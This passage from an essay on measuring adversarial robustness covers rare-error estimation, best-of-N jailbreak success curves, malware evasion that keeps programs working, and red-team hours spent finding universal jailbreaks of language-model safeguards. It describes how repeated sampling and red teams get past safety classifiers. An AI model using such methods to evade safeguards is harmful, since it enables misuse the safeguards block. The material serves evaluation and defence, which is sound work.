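4. Repeat from step 2 until the lead reaches zero, which means that the classifier errs.

Each full round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, so twelve rounds reach 10⁻¹². With 100 moves per copy, the twelve rounds take about 1.2 million passes through the network, compared with 10¹⁴ for plain sampling. The method also produces adversarial examples when it reaches an error. If no error exists, it would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it and return zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

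This procedure misses the pinhole because the lead does not shrink near it. The samples gather where the ordinary part of the network is weakest and stall there, while the running estimate keeps falling. With a threshold of 10⁻³⁰, the program would return zero even though the true probability, 2.5 × 10⁻²⁵, is above the threshold.

Even an exact probability would be a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of equal size, and an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker reduce the true class's lead by up to twice its size. A single gradient step then causes an error, but a random change within the same budget does so with probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, because the changes to different pixels nearly cancel out. Webb and colleagues argue that many applications can accept a small enough risk of failure. That argument is reasonable for accidental errors such as sensor noise, but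 an attacker does not choose changes at random.

### Success over repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attacker can repeat a harmful request, with or without small variations, until one attempt succeeds. Let S(k) be the average success rate over a set of requests when the attacker gets k attempts at each. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier findings that, both for solving mathematical problems and for jailbreaking models with text, images or audio,

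−log S(k) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are positive constants. Suppose 10% of requests succeed within ten attempts and b is 0.5. A hundred times as many attempts make the left side ten times smaller, so the law predicts a success rate of 79% after 1,000 attempts.

If each attempt at a single request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average failure rate across requests can still follow a power law because requests differ in difficulty. After many attempts, most of the remaining failures come from requests with a very small p.

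*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses differences in difficulty between requests to predict the success rate over many attempts from the results of a few. Its method, SABER, makes several attempts at each request and fits a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, to the requests' success probabilities. For large k, the average probability that all k attempts at a request fail is proportional to k⁻ᵅ, where α describes how common very difficult requests are. A smaller α means that more requests are very difficult and that the failure rate falls more slowly with additional attempts.

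The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the number of attempts. The paper reports such a reversal against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. An invented example shows how it happens:

| | α | β | Success after one attempt | Success after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% | 93% |
| Attack B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 78% |

An evaluation with one attempt per request would pick attack B and greatly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker. But the extrapolation predicts only the results of repeating the same attack, so it does not show whether the evaluator has missed a stronger one.

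The prediction also depends on requests for which there may be almost no data. If 100 attempts at a request all fail, its success probability could be zero or 2%. At 2%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Under a Beta distribution, every request has some chance of succeeding, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. If 10% of requests were immune to the attack, the prediction for very large numbers of attempts would be about ten percentage points too high.

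The language-model counterpart of the pinhole is a request that succeeds once in 10²⁵ attempts. No realistic number of attempts would distinguish it from one that never succeeds, and its probability on the fitted curve would depend mainly on the results for the other requests. The difference hardly matters if an attacker can only repeat the same attack, but it matters a great deal if someone later finds the wording that works every time.

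## What can be claimed about a classifier's security

No check can show that an evaluator has found the strongest attack, so a security claim has to match the evidence behind it. Evaluators make three kinds of claim:

| Claim | What it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| These attacks succeeded this often | A record of the attacks, settings, inputs and threat model | A repeat of the same test with a different result |
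| No permitted change succeeds on these inputs | A certificate for each input | One adversarial example within the certified budget |
| Breaking the classifier takes at least this much effort | A proof, a hardness assumption or strong evidence about every attacker in the threat model | One attacker who succeeds with less |

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* points out that a single adversarial example cannot refute a robust accuracy figure, because the figure already allows for some failures. If someone finds a stronger attack, an accurate record of what weaker attacks achieved is still correct, but it can no longer be read as the worst case.

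### Rewriting "62% robust accuracy at 8/255"

Suppose a company runs AutoAttack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and writes that "the model has 62% robust accuracy at 8/255". The sentence leaves out the data, the norm and the attack, and it presents an upper limit as the true value. The evaluation supports only this:

The standard version of AutoAttack had full access to the model and could change each colour value by at most 8/255. It left 6,200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified, so robust accuracy on these images under that limit is at most 62%.

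With more facts, the company could claim more. The figures here are invented:

| Added fact | What the company could then add |
|---|---|
| The model classifies 8,800 of the unaltered pictures correctly | AutoAttack broke 2,600 pictures, or 30% of those the model had got right |
| The test pictures are a random sample | Robust accuracy on new pictures from the same source is at most 62.8%, with 95% confidence |
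| A verifier certified 4,100 of the pictures | Robust accuracy on the test pictures is between 41% and 62% |
| An outside team designed an attack for this model and broke 50 more pictures | Robust accuracy on the test pictures is at most 61.5% |
| A minimum-norm attack recorded the smallest change it found for each picture | There is an upper limit on robust accuracy at every budget, not just at 8/255 |

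Only the verifier provides a minimum, however little the outside team gained.

An average also doesn't show which pictures are easy to attack. With ten equally common classes, an average of 62% could mean 62% in every class, or 77.5% in eight classes and 0% in the other two. A user who cares mainly about those two classes would need the figure for each class.

### Changes that alter the true label

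Even a certificate covers only the changes that the threat model permits. Using a norm budget means assuming that no change within it alters the true label, which is not always true. Suppose that adding a bar of six white pixels turns a handwritten 1 into a 7. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the change has an ℓ2 size of √6 ≈ 2.4, which a budget of 3 permits. Because the evaluation still uses the original label, it counts the correct output, "7", as an error and treats a classifier that outputs "1" as robust.

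The better an attack is at finding perturbations that change a picture's correct label, the more misleading its success rate becomes. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than give them all the same answer. At 8/255, perturbations that change the correct label are probably rare in photographs of animals, but the norm does not prevent them.

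*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Of two pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original, one can look almost identical to it and the other obviously different. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change in any of the usual norms. The same limit on distance can therefore allow a change that alters the label and rule out one that nobody would notice.

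### Attackers who do not need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. They classify attackers by what they may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version that people cannot tell from the original | No compelling example found |
| A version with the same content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to evade copyright detection |
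| Anything that does not arouse suspicion | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards are watching |
| Anything with the required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | An object that unlocks a stolen phone by imitating its owner's face |

People who watch an illegal stream will accept a cropped picture or one filmed from a television screen. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over without knowing any machine learning.

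Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier, which had resisted many attacks within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only the background, leaving the digit readable, and accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, found an error after a median of six queries without access to the model's weights. A larger budget would not help, because one large enough to cover the background changes would also allow images of other digits.

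The simplest attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the running example misclassifies 12.7% of such pictures, so this takes about eight attempts on average. Against an undefended network with a 5% error rate, the attack would take 20. Adversarial training makes this attack easier because it lowers clean accuracy.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose the undefended network classifies 95% of ordinary pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones, while the example classifier gets 87.3% of ordinary pictures and at most 44.04% of attacked ones right. The example classifier then makes fewer errors overall only if at least 15% of all pictures come from attackers. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, recommends basing such choices on an estimate of the conditions in which the classifier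 will be used. The paper reproduces a comparison for another defense, in which the break-even share is 7.1%.

### Programs that must still work

A malware classifier sees a list of features, but the attacker has to deliver a working program. DREBIN, a detector for Android malware, records which components an app contains, such as permissions and web addresses. To change one entry in this list, an attacker may have to add code that changes several others. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these others side-effect features. They identify four constraints on attacks that change real objects:

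- **Available transformations.** The attacker may only be able to make some kinds of change, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered malware must still do what the original did.
- **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive routine steps such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

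Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object exists only if an attack on its features also exists. The reverse holds if the attacker can turn every permitted change of features into a valid object. A certificate for feature lists therefore protects against real malware only if it covers every feature list that an altered, working program could have.

Norm budgets often do not meet this condition. One earlier study limited attackers to 20 changed features, but evading Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN, takes more than 50 on average. A certificate for up to 20 changes could be correct and still not stop the attack.

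Pierazzi and colleagues added code from harmless apps to malicious ones, in places where it would never run. Whenever their code-editing software did not fail, they could turn a detected malicious app into one that evaded detection, in most cases with less than 100 seconds of editing. Sec-SVM forced them to change more features, but this gave it little protection. They conclude that measuring an attacker's effort with a norm overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. Sec-SVM also missed 1,844 of the 5,952 malicious test apps before anyone altered them, compared with 622 for the ordinary version. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) likewise treats attacks on working programs as the accurate measure of the threat.

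### The case for norm-bounded tests

Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether norms are meaningful for data other than images, or even for images, but they use norms because most attacks do. A better reason is that a computer can check exactly whether a change is within the budget. If the budget is small enough to preserve the label, the computer can also grade the classifier's answer without human help. Gilmer and colleagues concede that no obvious function can decide whether an arbitrary edit preserves a picture's content. A verifier also needs a precise set of permitted changes before it can prove anything.

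Failing a norm-bounded test also limits what can be claimed about security against real attackers. A real attacker who can make every change within the budget, and others too, must succeed at least as often as one limited to it. A classifier with at most 44% accuracy at 8/255 therefore has at most 44% accuracy against an attacker who can also rotate and crop the pictures.

Passing the test is weaker evidence. According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers introduced the test as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. The most successful defenses instead trained classifiers directly for the test, which helped little under other threat models. A norm-bounded test is thus better suited to rejecting a classifier than to approving one. For approval, Gilmer and colleagues suggest also testing on kinds of edit that the developer did not use in training.

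### Bounded attackers in cryptography

Cryptographers also claim security only against attackers with limited resources. Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key and no attack is faster than trying every key. At 10¹⁸ keys per second, trying all of them would take about 11 trillion years, and each additional bit would double the time.

Nobody has proved that faster attacks on such ciphers are impossible, so the claim depends on an assumption. For many other systems, cryptographers prove a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the system efficiently could also solve some well-studied mathematical problem efficiently. Security then depends on the stated assumption that this problem is hard. Many systems can share one assumption, so decades of failed attempts to solve the problem efficiently are evidence that all of them are secure.

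Ordinary image classifiers have no such reduction. The NP-completeness of finding adversarial examples doesn't provide one, because it concerns the hardest networks, whereas a cipher must be hard to break for almost every key. Garg and colleagues' classifier has one, but its security comes from digital signatures on the inputs.

Classifiers also have no secret equivalent to a cryptographic key, which an attacker lacks even when they know a system's whole design. Pierazzi and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the classifier, following Kerckhoffs' principle that a system's security should not depend on hiding its design. Because classifiers have neither a key nor a reduction, claims about how much effort it takes to break one rest on the record of attempts to do so.

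### Hours of effort against language-model safeguards

Evaluators of language models increasingly report this record in hours. Developers use classifiers and other safeguards to block dangerous requests, and hire groups of people, called red teams, to try to get past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a method that works for many forbidden requests.

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system and over seven hours in another released six months later. A publicly known method was enough for the first system, but the second required a new one. The institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, though the time needed varies widely with the developer, the type of request and whether the model's weights are public. The institute's red team needed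 about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The time a team takes to attack a classifier successfully is only an upper bound, as is accuracy under attack. If one team succeeds in seven hours, the minimum time needed by people with the same skills and access is at most seven hours. Another team might be faster, and once someone publishes the method, others may need only minutes.

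*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also counts successful attacks per query. Participants in its tests tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Safeguard | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
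|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The rate fell by half between the first two systems, but the counts are small. If both systems had the same true rate and vulnerabilities occurred independently, the second would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time.

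The results also depend on who attacks. No participant found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on a later version without finding such an attack. If every hour had the same chance of success, we could say with 95% confidence that similar participants would need at least 570 hours on average to find one. Attackers with better tools might need far fewer. The number of hours spent can also be uncertain. For an earlier test, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

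*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out what a developer must show before treating a red team's effort as the minimum real attackers would need. Red-team members must be more competent on average than the attackers considered, who are novices with less than $30,000, and must have competitive resources and good incentives. The test requests must be representative, the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the deployed ones, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use.

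For each red-team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent, and adds time for account bans. The developer then estimates how many people would persist for that long. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

| | Time needed | People out of 1,000 who would persist |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 40 weeks | 10 |
| With the model and its safeguards | 25 weeks | 30 |
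| With the model but no safeguards | 10 weeks | 100 |

If everyone who persists succeeds, releasing the model with safeguards adds 20 successful attackers instead of 90. A developer can compare this estimate with a limit set in advance to decide whether to release the model, as the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains.

A newly published jailbreak could cut the 25 weeks to just over 10. Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep testing after release and to forecast the risk at least a month ahead, so that they have time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. An effort estimate needs a date because new attacks can lower it, whereas a certificate for a fixed classifier stays valid whatever attacks people invent later.
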